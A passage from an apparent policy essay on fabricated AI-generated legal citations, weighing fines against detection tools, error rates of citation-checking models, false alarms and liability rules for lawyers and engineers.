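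At the lowest error rate Liu and colleagues measured, a brief with 27 citations has about a 28% chance of containing at least one fake. If courts noticed one in five briefs with fake citations and fined each lawyer $3,000, skipping the citation check would cost a lawyer $168 per brief on average (0.28 × 0.2 × $3,000). The check takes two and a quarter hours, worth $450 at $200 an hour, so a lawyer who thought only about the fine would skip it.

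If automatic checks raised the share of such briefs that courts notice to four in five, the average fine per brief would rise to $672, and checking would be the cheaper choice. Without better detection, the fine would have to be above $8,000 to have the same effect. Real lawyers also worry about their reputations, clients and licences, so many would check anyway. But the comparison suggests that courts could use better detection instead of ruinous fines.

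The simplest check is whether a cited case exists. According to Hicks, Free Law Project's software can compare all the citations in a brief with more than 18 million in its database and flag those it cannot find. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is harder. Demir tested "decision models", which choose among fixed answers instead of writing text and cost less than six cents per 1,000 questions. The models had to pick what a cited case had decided from a set of options, or answer that none was right. When the right answer was missing, the most cautious model still picked a wrong one 30% of the time. It also rejected the right answer in 26% of the questions that included it.

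Even a fairly accurate tool would produce many false alarms, because most citations are genuine. Suppose 100 of 10,000 citations are fake. A tool that catches 84 of them but also flags 2% of the genuine ones would raise 198 false alarms. A court should therefore not punish anyone because of a flag alone. It could return the document automatically and give the filer two days to correct the citation or supply a copy of the case.

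Shay Elbaum's proposal, which also appears in Lawyer Ex Machina, would require everyone to attach copies of the unpublished cases they cite. This takes little effort and makes the filer look for the case. The copy would have to come from a recognized database, because a filer could otherwise supply invented text, as happened in *Mata*.

Under these measures, individuals in small organizations would have a narrower personal duty than many courts and commentators have in mind. A lawyer should have to open every case they cite, and an engineer should have to limit the agent's keys, test the backups and report an incident the same day. Those tasks take little effort and are within one person's control. If someone skips them, a professional body or employer can punish that person without taking their savings. The company and its insurer should pay for the damage. In the $2 million example, taking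 everything the engineer owns would cover only 5% of the loss.
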